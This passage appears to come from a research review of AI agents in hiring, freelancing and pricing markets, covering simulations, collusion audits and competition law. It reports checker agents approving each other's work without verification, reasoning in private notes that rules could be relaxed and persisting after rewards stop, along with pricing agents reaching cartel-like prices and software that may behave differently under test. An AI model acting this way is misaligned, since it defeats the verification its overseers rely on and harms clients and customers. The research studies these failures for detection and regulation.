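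The material still identifies strong applicants, but so few, and at such a cost, that it becomes hardly worth requesting. Qian and Yu prove that as the differences in θ grow, the best hiring rule approaches one based on the record alone. For cases where the material still has some value, they propose a *dual-track* rule, under which the employer hires people with strong records without asking for a letter and lets some of the others compete for the remaining places with written material.

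This result assumes that, among people with the same record, skill at exaggerating is unrelated to hidden quality. Cowgill and colleagues' results for writers from non-English-speaking countries suggest that experts are sometimes better at using AI. If so, letters would stay more informative. In the model, an employer that ignores the burden on applicants may also keep requiring material that no longer affects whom it hires.

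Relying on an applicant's record can exclude good people who have not had a chance to build one. Qian and Yu describe a 2026 paper by Ashlagi and colleagues, who found that a fairly cheap assessment between the written application and the full evaluation can give such applicants another chance.

Simply asking for more written work is likely to backfire. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows this with a model in which AI saves weak applicants more effort than it saves strong ones. Suppose being taken for strong is again worth 40 units of effort, and each page of a portfolio takes a weak applicant 10 units and a strong one 5. Requiring four pages is enough to discourage weak applicants, and those pages take strong applicants 20 units. If AI lowers the effort per page to 4 units for weak applicants and 3 for strong ones, the employer has to require ten pages, so strong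 applicants need 30 units to stand out even though each page takes them less effort.

Vaccari suggests relying instead on evidence that is hard to produce with AI, such as a supervised work trial. If the trial takes strong applicants much less effort than weak ones, it can distinguish them, as the letter used to. In the earlier market with two jobs, sorting workers correctly raised average output by 7.5, so giving everyone a trial is worthwhile only if each trial costs the employer and applicant less than 7.5 combined.

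More testing does not always give employers more information, because AI companies may respond to it. In one case Vaccari analyses, when employers can run longer trials, a monopoly provider stops selling to strong applicants and instead helps weak applicants match the strong ones. If several companies sell the same existing technology, competition pushes the price down to the cost of computing, and applications fully reveal ability.

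Interviews have a similar purpose. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) models researchers who can either learn their field deeply or use AI to publish more papers with little understanding. Recruiters see how many papers each researcher has published and whether they passed an interview. Everyone who understands the field passes, but so do some who don't.

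Suppose a job is worth 100 to a researcher, and the extra effort of studying deeply instead of relying on AI is a loss of 30. If the interview screens out 60% of those who lack understanding, deep study raises a researcher's chance of being hired by 60 percentage points. That gain is worth 60, more than the loss of 30, so researchers study deeply. If the interview screens out only 20%, the gain is worth 20, so they rely on AI.

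Even a good interview can fail if recruiters start with low expectations. In one of the model's five equilibria, no researcher studies deeply, so recruiters assume that anyone who passes was lucky and hire nobody. A researcher who did study deeply would do the extra work and still not get the job. This is an empty outcome, because the interview result has no effect on who gets hired. It can occur only when publications alone are not enough to make someone worth hiring.

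Pal and Park describe proposals in mathematics and computer science to give more weight to evidence that AI has affected less. One would have recruiters consider at most three works per applicant and add "chalk talks", in which candidates explain their research at a blackboard. A summit of mathematicians recommended more in-person assessment and less weight on the text of a dissertation.

AI could lower the cost of interviews enough for employers to interview every applicant, but applicants could also use AI to answer. Pal and Park's model implies that this would weaken the incentive to learn. If an applicant's software reduced the share of unprepared people that interviews detect from 60% to 20%, deep study would no longer be worth the effort in the example. When one bot interviews another, the result may depend mostly on which software the applicant uses. That would be a fair test if the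 same software would also do the job, as in markets where the workers are AI agents.

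## What happens in markets where agents hire and check other agents?

An employer can test the same software that will do the job, which should make hiring an AI agent simpler than hiring a person. In simulated markets, agents that hire can usually tell good work from complete failures. But agents that check each other's work often start approving it without checking when they are rewarded for approving it, and many continue after the reward stops. Researchers have barely tested whether employers' agents could also hold wages down.

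### When the worker is software

*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that two old hiring problems will persist in markets for AI workers. *Adverse selection* arises because a client cannot see a worker's ability before hiring. If the client offers everyone the average rate, the best workers may go elsewhere. *Moral hazard* arises because the client cannot see everything a worker does once hired. Many AI services charge by the token, a short piece of text, so an agent can earn more by writing longer answers than the client needs. A reputation based on past work helps with both problems, but works differently for software.

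One agent can do many jobs at once. If it finishes 200 jobs in a day, clients soon learn how good it is, but it can also cheat 200 clients before the first review appears. The agent with the best record can take all the work, whereas a busy human freelancer has to turn some away, which gives less established workers a chance.

An agent has no living costs, so it can accept any pay that covers its computing. Clients can then try an unknown agent for little money, which reduces adverse selection. But once an agent has agreed to a low fixed price, its operator profits from using less computing than the job needs, and the client may not notice.

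Agents can also acquire skills quickly, which makes old reviews less reliable. An operator can switch an agent to a better or cheaper model overnight and keep the same name and reviews.

An agent with bad reviews can also easily return under a new name and look like any other newcomer. A platform can discourage this by giving newcomers a poor starting reputation, but then honest newcomers struggle to get their first job.

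### Competing for jobs in AI-Work

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a simulated freelancing platform called AI-Work. In each of 100 rounds, an agent either bids on jobs or trains one of its skills. Every job has a type and a posted budget, and the platform ranks the bids by

score = reputation^0.6 × (budget / bid)^0.4

If one agent has a reputation of 0.8 and bids the full budget, a rival with a reputation of 0.6 has to bid about 65% of the budget to match its score.

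No one can observe an agent's skill directly, not even the agent itself. Each training session closes a tenth of the gap to perfect skill, so about seven sessions halve the gap. More skilled agents do better work, which raises their public reputation for that type of job. Recent results count more toward this reputation than old ones.

Chiu and colleagues had eight language models from 2025 compete with two simple fixed rules for 16 jobs a round. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, earned the most, with 15% of all income. It won jobs at 55% of the budget on average, and nearly always won as many as it could handle. GPT-5 won fewer jobs, but at 74% of the budget, and earned only 3% less. Llama 4 Maverick never trained, and earned less than either fixed rule.

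A good reputation did not guarantee high earnings. One of the fixed rules always bid 80% of the budget on the best-paid jobs. Its average reputation almost equalled GPT-OSS-120B's, but it earned less than half as much.

GPT-5 agents instructed to assess their own ability, study their rivals and plan several rounds ahead gained about 1.5 times the market share of other GPT-5 agents. Prompts of similar length with a different structure helped less. Market share is relative, so this advantage would disappear if every agent had the same instructions.

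### Who gets the work, and at what price

A few agents can take most of the work even when none of them has a strategy. In another AI-Work experiment, 100 programs acted at random. Inequality among them, measured by the Gini coefficient (0 when everyone gets the same, close to 1 when one agent gets everything), was 0.70 with one type of job. It fell to 0.24 with 64 types, because agents have a separate reputation for each type and can specialise.

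The language-model experiment could not show one agent taking over the market, because each agent could do at most three of the 16 jobs (19%) in a round.

Human freelancing sites have a similar problem. Lukac and Grow (2020), in *Reputation systems and recruitment in online labor markets*, describe how reputation systems can create winner-takes-all markets where reputation no longer reflects ability. A lucky early review brings a worker more jobs, which bring more reviews. At the extreme, the outcome is empty because the choice of worker no longer depends on who can do the job best.

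Pay in AI-Work fell when agents could see the previous round's winning prices. Late in the runs, winning bids averaged 61% of the budget, compared with 71% when prices were secret. Bichler and colleagues, by contrast, found that sellers charged more when they could see their rivals' prices. One possible reason for the difference is that ten or more agents usually competed in AI-Work, which makes coordination harder than in a market with two sellers.

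The size of the fall is weak evidence about real pay. AI-Work leaves out the cost of computing, so its agents can keep lowering their bids without ever making a loss.

When clients paid for quality instead of a flat fee, their average benefit rose from 0.31 to 0.66 on the researchers' scale. Agents also tended to train more, but this depended on how the reputation system worked. Some of the increase in clients' benefit may come from paying less for bad work.

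### Diagon: trading with strangers

AI-Work's platform chooses the workers and measures their performance. *When Agent Markets Arrive* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes Diagon, a market where agents do both themselves. Diagon has 25 agents from five model families, and every agent is both a client and a contractor. Each receives two tasks a round, such as writing code or querying data, and must hire another agent for each.

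The other agents submit sealed bids with a price and a proposal. After inspecting the finished work, the client pays between 50% and 100% of the agreed price, and this percentage goes on both agents' public records. Every six rounds, the market removes the poorest agent and adds a copy of the richest, with the same model and skills but no record.

After 24 rounds, agents in this market had $166 on average, compared with about $50 for agents that had to do their own tasks. Liu and colleagues report a 3.2-fold difference and attribute it to specialisation, since trade lets each task go to an agent with the right skills. The success rate rose from 50% to 59%.

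But much of the extra wealth may come from how the simulation pays for work. A self-sufficient agent earns a task's reward in proportion to the quality of its work. In the market, according to the paper's profit formula, the client receives the full reward even if the work is worthless. Suppose a task has a reward of $10, costs $1 to do and succeeds half the time. A self-sufficient agent gains $4 on average, while a client and contractor gain $9 between them, which is 2.25 times as much without any improvement in the work.

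Trading also has costs because agents need computing power to write bids and judge work. When tasks were worth a tenth as much, these costs exceeded the gains and agents went bankrupt.

In 42% of transactions, the client paid less than 95% of the agreed price, which the researchers count as a dispute. Most disputes followed bad work. Clients paid 59% of the price on average for complete failures and 98% for fully correct work. They also underpaid for 14% of adequate work, and these cases make up about one dispute in five. Underpayment for adequate work did not decline over time. Clients have a motive to underpay because they receive the full reward either way, and underpaying harms only their record.

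### Why more information and more competition made Diagon worse

When agents could see each other's model family, the share of trades between different families fell from 86% to 67%. Choosing partners at random would give 83%, so agents had not favoured their own family when families were hidden. An agent that hires only within its family has four candidates instead of 24, so it is less likely to find one with the right skills.

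Proposals from the same model family resembled each other even when the family was hidden. In the résumé experiments, language models preferred their own writing, but in Diagon the visible family label seems to have mattered more than the writing style.

Two thirds of trades were still between families, so Liu and colleagues go too far when they say that this division eliminates the gains from specialisation. They also ran each variation of the market only once.

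Stronger competition worsened every measure the researchers tested. The market replaced three agents every three rounds instead of one every six. That is six times as many replacements, or 24 over 24 rounds in a market of 25 agents, although the researchers describe it as tripling the pressure. Each replacement is a copy of a winning agent and arrives without a record, so clients know less about the agents they hire. Copying a few winners also reduces the variety of skills that makes trade worthwhile.

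Diagon treats a newcomer's average payment as zero, although no agent with a record can average below 50%. This removes one reason to abandon a bad record, but it also puts skilled newcomers behind every established agent. AI-Work instead starts newcomers at the market's recent average, so an agent with a below-average reputation would gain by taking a new name, though neither simulation lets agents do this.

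Telling Diagon's agents to be honest led to more disputes and lower pay for contractors. The researchers count this as a failure, but clients that judge bad work honestly should pay less for it.

### Agents that approve each other's work

Diagon's clients save money by rejecting work, but other checkers have an incentive to accept it. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game, introduced by Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in which two agents each do a task and then accept or reject the other's work. The rule is to accept only after reading the complete log of how the partner did the task. But the logs are too long to send, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject.

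The reward depends only on whether the verdict is right. An agent earns 10 points for accepting correct work or rejecting faulty work. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the work was correct 87% of the time, so an agent that always accepts earns an average of 8.7 points per verdict, while one that follows the rule earns 1.3. The incentive to always accept grows as agents improve, because rejecting a more reliable partner's work is wrong more often.

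In Shi and co-authors' tests of ten models, both agents accepted unchecked work at some point in 93.6% of runs, but never in the first round. The agents first had to learn from feedback that their rejections were usually wrong, and they often wrote in their private notes that the rule could be relaxed.

Always accepting and always rejecting are both empty outcomes, because the verdict doesn't depend on the quality of the work. An agent that followed either rule perfectly would still not have found the faulty work.

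Each agent earns more by accepting, regardless of its partner's verdict, so the mutual approval that researchers call "collusion" does not require the agents to cooperate. Some pairs made an explicit agreement, but most pairs in the next experiment did not.

### Approval that outlasts its reward

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested what happens once mutual approval has begun. He let pairs of agents play until both had accepted in two rounds, then saved their full history so he could continue from the same point several times, changing one thing each time. The study used three models, with 15 pairs per model.

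The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next four or five rounds.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents told that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stopped, past chat erased | 0% | 100% | 45% |
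| Rewards stopped, all memory erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received rewards never approved each other's work, so the reward was needed to start the behaviour but not to keep it going.

The penalty applied to every acceptance without a complete log, but it may have had little effect because it only cancelled the reward. When the partner's work was correct, accepting earned 10 points and lost 10, while rejecting earned nothing, so the agent was better off rejecting only when the work was faulty. An audit message that named the violation had a clear effect on GPT-6-Luna but a much smaller one on the other models.

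Replacing one agent did not change the other's behaviour much. After the rewards stopped, the remaining agent still accepted unchecked work in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. The newcomer always rejected, so mutual approval ended.

When the rewards continued, mutual approval usually came back. With GPT-6-Luna, it returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, while pairs of new agents reached it in 2 of 15. With Gemini, it returned in 13 of 15 runs, while new pairs reached it in 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always reached it, even when both agents were new. Having one experienced agent speeds up the return to mutual approval partly because only the newcomer has to change. Using a different model for the newcomer did not prevent mutual approval from returning.

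Cahyono cites Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), who found that coordination between Q-learning sellers is fragile with new rivals because each program has adapted to the one it trained with. The language models in Cahyono's study had instead learned to accept a summary as good enough evidence, which they could do with any partner.

The models kept this belief in memory, but not all in the same part. Erasing the past chat stopped the behaviour completely in GPT-6-Luna but had no effect on DeepSeek. Erasing only the private notes made little difference to any of the models. An operator that clears only part of an agent's memory may therefore leave the behaviour intact.

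Repairing the task so that agents could send complete logs ended mutual approval immediately. The agents then accepted only 2 of 135 deliberately faulty pieces of work, although they still remembered everything. A complete log shows whether the work is correct, so an agent can both follow the rule and earn the reward. The result also shows that the agents had not been accepting everything merely out of habit. But the test lasted only three rounds and did not restore the limit on messages afterwards, so the agents might still have accepted summaries if they had no alternative.

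The persistence may be weaker in other settings. Cahyono studied only pairs that had begun approving each other's work within ten rounds, and his agents kept their entire history unless he erased it. Agents that remember only a summary might behave differently.

### Could employers' agents hold wages down?

Employers compete for workers by raising wages, much as sellers compete for customers by cutting prices. Suppose two employers each earn 20 per worker before paying the wage. Each attracts a number of workers equal to its own wage minus half the other's.

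- If the employers compete, each pays 13.33, hires 6.67 workers and earns 44.4.
- If they maximise their joint profit, each pays 10, hires 5 workers and earns 50.
- If one pays 10 and the other raises its wage to 12.50, the second attracts 7.5 workers and earns 56.25.

Each employer is therefore tempted to raise its wage, just as a seller is tempted to cut its price. If a raise would permanently lead to competitive wages, employers can sustain the low wage when the discount factor δ is at least 0.53. Workers lose a quarter of their pay, and employers hire a quarter fewer of them.

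*Horizontal Collusion and Parallel Wage-Setting*, a 2023 law review article, argues that coordination on wages, including tacit coordination, is likely to last longer and do more harm than coordination on prices. The article is about employers in general, not algorithms.

The most direct test with algorithms is a simulation in *Implications of algorithmic wage setting on online labor platforms* (Dawid, Harting and Neugart, 2023). Two firms set wages using Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. The competitive wage was 19.6, and the wage that maximised the firms' joint profit was 5.2.

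Wages depended on whether the algorithm used a sample of past rounds or only the latest round in each update. With a sample, wages nearly always ended up close to the competitive level. With only the latest round, they fell well below that level in every run and came close to 5.2 in most.

Hiding the firms' wages from each other made little difference to the wages they paid. A firm that cannot see a rival's raise cannot respond to it directly, so fear of retaliation probably did not keep wages low. It seems more likely that the firms failed to learn, as in many of the Q-learning markets with high prices. Low wages largely disappeared when there were four or five firms.

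There seems to be no comparable experiment with language models setting wages. If the workers are also AI agents, employers may have little to gain from coordinating, because competition between agents that anyone can copy should already push their pay towards the cost of computing. No operator would accept less for long. Coordination between employers is a greater risk for human workers, who cannot easily move to another employer, or for agents with a reputation that rivals cannot match.

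Field evidence on wage-setting algorithms is just as limited. Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* reviewed 500 companies that sell AI tools for managing workers and classified 20 as highly likely to use machine learning to set pay. This suggests that such tools exist, but not that employers using them coordinate.

Human employers have fixed wages. ProMarket describes a US case in which firms with more than 90% of a labour market shared pay data and conspired for two decades. *Wage Fixing*, a theoretical study of such cartels, finds that they also lower wages at employers outside the cartel, because those employers face less competition for workers. Both sources concern explicit collusion, and neither shows that software would reach the same result without an agreement.

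Employers can also pay workers less than they are worth without coordinating. Roussille and Scuderi (2026), in *Bidding for Talent*, used data from a US job search platform to test different explanations of how firms set wages. Models in which firms respond strategically to each other did not fit the data. A model in which each firm uses its own market power fit better, and it puts wages 19.5% below workers' value to the firm on average. Low pay on a platform is therefore weak evidence that employers' algorithms are coordinating.

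## How can tacit coordination and empty outcomes be detected?

A high price can come from coordination, from high costs, or from software that never learned to undercut. Someone who sees only the price usually can't tell which. A regulator can use a seller's sales records to estimate whether a lower price would have earned the seller more, and a copy of the software to check whether rivals punish price cuts. Most tests for empty outcomes instead change the preferences or abilities that should affect the result and check whether it changes.

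### Prices alone

Very stable prices are weak evidence of coordination. In Lee's four-seller experiment, GPT sellers' prices never settled, yet their customers were worse off than customers of the Claude sellers, whose prices were steadier. Prices can also be stable because sellers have already competed them down and have little reason to change them.

When a firm's pricing changes suddenly after it adopts new software, researchers can compare its behaviour before and after, as in the study of German petrol stations, but they can't tell from the change alone what caused it.

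How prices respond to costs can be more informative. Suppose every seller's cost in the four-seller market rises from 1.00 to 1.10. The competitive price rises by almost the full 0.10, from 1.33 to 1.43, because customers have no cheaper seller to go to. The monopoly price rises by only about 0.025, because at 2.05 a further increase drives many customers out of the market. A market stuck at 3.00 would not respond. But these figures depend on the demand formula, and competitive prices can also be slow to change when firms have long contracts or find repricing expensive.

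One seller's price following another's is also not enough to show coordination. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that in the two-seller market, a seller that cares only about profit in the current round will respond to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price 29% to 44% as much. When they told a small OpenAI model to consider only the current round, its prices still rose and fell with its rival's previous price. Fish and colleagues had treated such a link as a sign of punishment.

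*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) proposes a more formal test for sellers that use Q-learning. An investigator simulates the prices that would result if each firm chose its program's settings competitively, and those that would result if the firms chose settings that suit them jointly. The investigator then uses a standard statistical test to see which simulation the real prices resemble. The investigator must know that the firms use Q-learning and have a good enough model of the market to simulate it.

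### The seller's own records

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose auditing a seller's regret. They count a seller as non-collusive if it charges close to the best price for itself, given what its rivals charge. An auditor can check this from that seller's records, without knowing its rivals' strategies or the demand formula.

In each round, the seller logs the probability it gave to each price, the price it actually charged and how much it sold. Suppose a seller in the four-seller market nearly always charges 2.05, as its rivals do, but occasionally tries every other price at random, including 1.61 in 1% of rounds. The audit has four steps:

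1. **Estimate sales at each price.** At 1.61 the seller serves 59% of potential customers. The auditor divides this by the probability of that price, so each such round counts as 0.59/0.01 = 59, and every other round counts as zero. The average over all rounds is 0.59, which is the right figure.
2. **Find the best replacement for each price.** At 2.05 the seller earned 0.20 per round, while 1.61 would have earned 0.355. Its regret is therefore about 0.15 for each round at 2.05.
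3. **Repeat this for every plausible cost.** The auditor may not know the seller's true cost, so it uses the one that gives the lowest regret.
4. **Add a margin for error.** The margin shrinks as the records grow. The seller fails if its regret plus the margin exceeds a set limit.

The original audit required sellers to try every price now and then. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement. If a seller never charged a certain price, the auditor assumes it would have sold as much as at the next lower price it did charge. This is the most it could have sold, since a higher price never attracts more customers. But the assumption can overstate a competitive seller's regret. If the seller only ever charged 1.33, the auditor would have to assume it could have sold just as much at 2.00, which gives a regret of 0.16. To pass, the seller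 still has to test some higher prices.

The third step creates the largest loophole. If the auditor accepts that the seller's cost might be 1.20 instead of 1.00, the regret from charging 2.05 falls from 0.15 to about 0.08. At a cost of 1.75, the regret is zero because 2.05 would be the seller's best price.

Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with two Q-learning sellers. The sellers usually charged 0.60 and 0.65, although the most profitable equilibrium prices for a single round were 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10 but 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30, so a regulator using the higher cost and a limit of 0.006 would have passed the seller. One remedy they mention is to require pricing software from outside vendors to log the cost the seller entered.

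The audit also needs a lot of data. Suppose there are 15 prices up to 2.05, the seller tries each at least 1% of the time, and the auditor wants to pass sellers with regret below 0.075 and fail those above 0.15. For 95% confidence, the formula in the 2025 paper requires about 31 billion rounds, or roughly a thousand years at one price per second. Because the margin for error counts against the seller, a much shorter record would fail even a perfectly competitive seller. In their simulation, the researchers left out this margin and compared the estimated regret with the limit after a million rounds, which is more practical but doesn't guarantee 95% confidence. They list the data requirement as an open problem.

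### High prices without regret

The audit uses the stricter measure introduced earlier as swap regret, because sellers can keep prices high without having any ordinary regret.

In one of Hartline and colleagues' examples, a seller can tell which customers value both products at no more than 0.50. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so it has no ordinary regret. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so it has swap regret. The 2025 paper proves that even without private information, one seller can lead a common type of learning algorithm into charging high prices while neither seller has any ordinary regret in the long run.

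High prices without threats are impossible if no seller has swap regret. Bichler and colleagues note that, in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, each firm's profit is then at most the margin from a single step between neighbouring prices. But an auditor has to test every seller for swap regret, since one of the two sellers in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' example of high prices without threats would have passed.

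Failing the audit also doesn't prove that a seller is coordinating. A seller stuck at 3.00 in Lee's market has a regret of about 0.51, more than three times that of a seller at the monopoly price, even though its price hurts both itself and its customers. Hartline and colleagues accept that such sellers fail because good pricing algorithms are widely available, so a firm has no legitimate reason to use a bad one. This is reasonable for a test of pricing quality, but a regulator that wants to know why prices are high needs more evidence.

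### Looking up every response

A regulator that can run a seller's finished program can see how the program would respond to situations that never occurred in the market. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) draws these responses as a graph. Each point is a pair of prices that two sellers might have charged in the last round, and an arrow leads from it to the pair they would charge next.

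With two sellers and three possible prices, the map has nine points, one for each pair of prices. If both sellers always charge the low price, every arrow leads to the point where both prices are low. If the sellers use temporary price wars to protect a high price, most arrows lead first to the low prices and then back to the high one. The auditor looks for this bottleneck and doesn't need to know the sellers' costs, customers' demand or even which prices are high.

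The researchers tested this on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs. The bottleneck measure and two related ones correlated with the collusion index at between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value. These correlations are strong enough to help choose which sellers to investigate, but too weak to decide a case.

The method also misses high prices sustained by the threat of permanent punishment. The three-price market has 101 equilibria, and 28 of them look competitive by these measures. In 27 of those 28, the sellers could keep charging a higher price, because any cut would lead to low prices forever. The arrows never lead back to the high price, so it forms a separate part of the map that the auditor doesn't measure.

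A language model that reads a long price history and its own notes can face far too many situations for an auditor to map this way, but the auditor can still test how it responds to a few chosen ones.

### Forcing a price cut

To test for punishment, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price. Tran and Yu adapted this test for language models, whose answers vary from run to run. They copy a running market, including each agent's history and notes, and force one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one round. Both versions then continue with the same random draws, so any difference between them should come from the cut.

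If both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced to drop to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut also charges 1.63 in the next round. The researchers count this as punishment only if the rival cuts its price by more than would maximise its current profit, and if the forced cut does not raise the first seller's overall profit.

As a check, the researchers tested agents that should punish and agents that should not. Q-learning programs responded with a cut 1.3 times as large as the original, and a language model told to punish also did so. The copying worked well for models on the researchers' own computers, where two untouched copies gave the same answer in 94% to 98% of cases. For models reached through OpenAI's online service, they matched in 23% to 45% of cases, so those results are noisier.

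The test can distinguish between markets that look identical from the outside. Tran and Yu trained a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against two kinds of scripted rival. One always copied the model's last price, and the other repeatedly undercut the model unless it started a costly price war. Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The table shows the results for one training run against each kind of rival, with the price-cutter's gain measured in rounds of competitive profit.

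| Trained against | Price | Collusion index | Rival's response to a 10% cut | Cutter's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival that copied its price | 2.00 | 0.96 | None | +0.39 |
| A rival that undercut it | 2.00 | 0.96 | Matched in full | −0.18 |

The first model had learned to avoid price cuts that could be punished, but it hadn't learned to punish them itself. The second had learned to match price cuts, which also made its copy less likely to cut prices. Customers paid the same in both markets, so the test helps explain a high price but doesn't measure the harm to them.

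The result also depends on the size of the price cut. Even against models that matched cuts, a cut of 5% or less was profitable, but a 20% cut lost money. Only four of the nine models trained against the undercutting rival made a 10% cut unprofitable.

Among nine language-model pricing agents without this training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight runs. Punishing price cuts is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for high prices.

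Forcing a price cut to test for coordination can also produce false alarms. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed that Q-learning programs responded to a price rise much as they did to a cut. When they filled price tables with random numbers, prices returned to their old level after a forced cut in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained programs. So a return to the old price is weak evidence of coordination on its own. The test is more reliable if it also forces a price rise and checks whether a longer series of cuts would be profitable.

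The test could miss some punishment, for example if a seller reacts only to price cuts that last several rounds. Software could also behave differently when it detects a test. Hartline and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's cars, which evaded emissions tests. An auditor can't exactly copy a live market with real customers, so they would need to build a realistic replica or try price cuts in some real markets and compare those markets with similar ones without the cuts.

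### What the agents write

Language models often explain their prices, so a regulator could search those explanations for signs of coordination. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested whether this would work, using nine models in markets with two sellers and eight of them in markets with three.

They first measured whether each model's reasoning matched its behaviour. In the two-seller markets, another language model listed the causal links each seller mentioned, such as "my rival's price affects my sales". Statistical tests showed which of these links appeared in the actual prices, sales and profits. A score of 1 means the two lists agree completely.

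| Model, two sellers | Match between reasoning and behaviour | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.67 | −2.20 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama had almost the same score, but one came close to monopoly profit and the other earned far less than under competition. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between the score and the collusion index was −0.30. With three sellers and a simpler measure of reasoning, the correlation was 0.25. Neither correlation was statistically significant, but nine models are enough to detect only a strong relationship, so a weaker one may still exist.

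The score is also less reliable when prices are stable. If a seller watches its rivals closely but nobody changes price, the statistics show no link between their prices, so the seller's reasoning looks unfaithful even if it is accurate. This may partly explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's low score.

Lee and Park compared how competitive or cooperative each model's language was with how it priced. The match was closest for the Claude models, which priced cooperatively when they wrote about cooperating. A regulator reading their reasoning could have noticed the coordination. But a search for cooperative language would have missed Mistral 7B, which never used any and still earned somewhat more than the competitive profit.

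What agents write can also falsely suggest coordination. When Tran and Yu let language-model traders send each other one message per round, about 80% of the messages proposed acting together. But no trader threatened another, and none responded to a forced deviation. Several pricing agents wrote about price wars, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

Written reasoning still helps auditors decide what to test. If an agent writes that it is keeping its price up to avoid a price war, an auditor can force it to cut the price and see whether a price war starts. The auditor can also edit the agent's notes and check whether its price changes, as Fish and colleagues did.

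### Testing for an empty outcome

The most direct test applies the definition by changing the preferences or qualities that should matter, keeping everything else the same, and running the agents again. In the earlier bargaining example, the seller's limit was 40, the buyer's was 80, and Nash's solution gave a price of 60. If the buyer's limit falls to 60, the price should fall to 50. If two agents settle on about 55 in both cases, the price doesn't reflect the buyer's limit. Language models' answers vary between runs, so the tester should repeat each case many times and compare the change in price with that variation.

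The tester has to decide beforehand what the result should depend on. In a large market with posted prices, for example, one buyer's price limit should affect whether that buyer buys, but not the posted price.

Several published tests are similar to this one. Cosentino and colleagues gave bargaining agents different priorities, and Cahyono planted faulty work for checking agents to find. Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money in a pricing market by ten, which should also multiply the prices by ten. One trained model had learned to charge half a unit more than its cost, which looked competitive only in the original units. At a cost of 1 it charged 1.50, close to the competitive price of 1.47, but at a cost of 10 it charged 10.50, when the competitive price was 14.70.

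In hiring, the equivalent test would swap the work records of a strong and a weak applicant but leave their letters unchanged. If the screener's ranking depends on ability, it should change. This test is inferred from the definition, though Pagan and colleagues' comparison of well-suited and moderately suited candidates comes close to it.

Employers can also check how well a ranking predicts later performance, as Galdin and Silbert did with freelancers' proposals. But employers see only how the people they hired perform. If a screener selects only excellent applicants, they may all do equally well, and its scores will seem not to predict performance. Employers could avoid this false alarm by giving a supervised test to a random sample of all applicants, including rejected ones.

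Bargaining researchers often measure the share of the available surplus that agents achieve, as Liang and Xu did. This shows whether agents miss worthwhile deals, but it can make an empty result look good. When a single item is for sale, any price between the buyer's and seller's limits captures the whole surplus, even one chosen at random. In Albayaydh and Zhao's experiment with two goods, an even split made without regard to what either side wanted still reached 75% of the best total.

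A correction that follows from the definition is to subtract what agents could achieve while ignoring preferences:

share due to preferences = (achieved − achieved when ignoring preferences) / (best possible − achieved when ignoring preferences)

In that experiment, a result of 75% would score 0, and a result of 90% would score 0.6.

Xu and colleagues and Pagan and colleagues both tested screeners by rewriting the same application with another model. If the application's rank changes, the writing tool matters, but the tester should compare its effect with the effect of ability. In Pagan and colleagues' tests, a candidate's fit for the job mattered far more than the writing tool, so the rankings were far from empty even though the screeners were biased. The tester also has to check that the new version keeps all the facts, since a weak model may leave out something the employer needs to know.

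### Who could run the tests

Anyone can collect posted prices to test for coordination, but most other tests require help from the firm, its software vendor or the platform it sells on. Hartline and colleagues suggest making sellers responsible for keeping the records that show they are competing. They also note that platforms such as Airbnb and eBay may want to recommend only pricing software that does not collude.

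A regulator without access can simulate a market instead. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann of Brazil's competition authority ran two language models as competing sellers in English and Portuguese. Prices settled above the competitive level even when the agents could not communicate, and the language affected the results. Such simulations can suggest where to look, but they don't show what a particular firm's agent does. Bichler and colleagues warn that knowing the model and its instructions is not enough, because prices also depend on details such as how the agent receives its price history.

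In bargaining, neither side can calculate the surplus alone to test for an empty outcome, because each knows only its own principal's limit. A platform that runs both agents could calculate it. In hiring, the employer has the performance records and can rerun its screener with altered applications. An outsider could send an employer matched applications written by different models, but would usually learn only which ones got a reply.

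## What does the law forbid when no one made an agreement?

Competition law in the United States and Europe forbids rivals to agree on prices, but a company may generally charge a high price because it expects its rivals to do the same. Tacit coordination between separate pricing agents is therefore mostly lawful. Cases are harder when rivals use the same vendor's software, and their outcomes have so far depended mainly on whether the software pools the rivals' confidential data. Hiring law prohibits discriminatory screening, but it seldom requires that a screener be able to tell good applicants from bad ones.

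### Agreements and parallel prices

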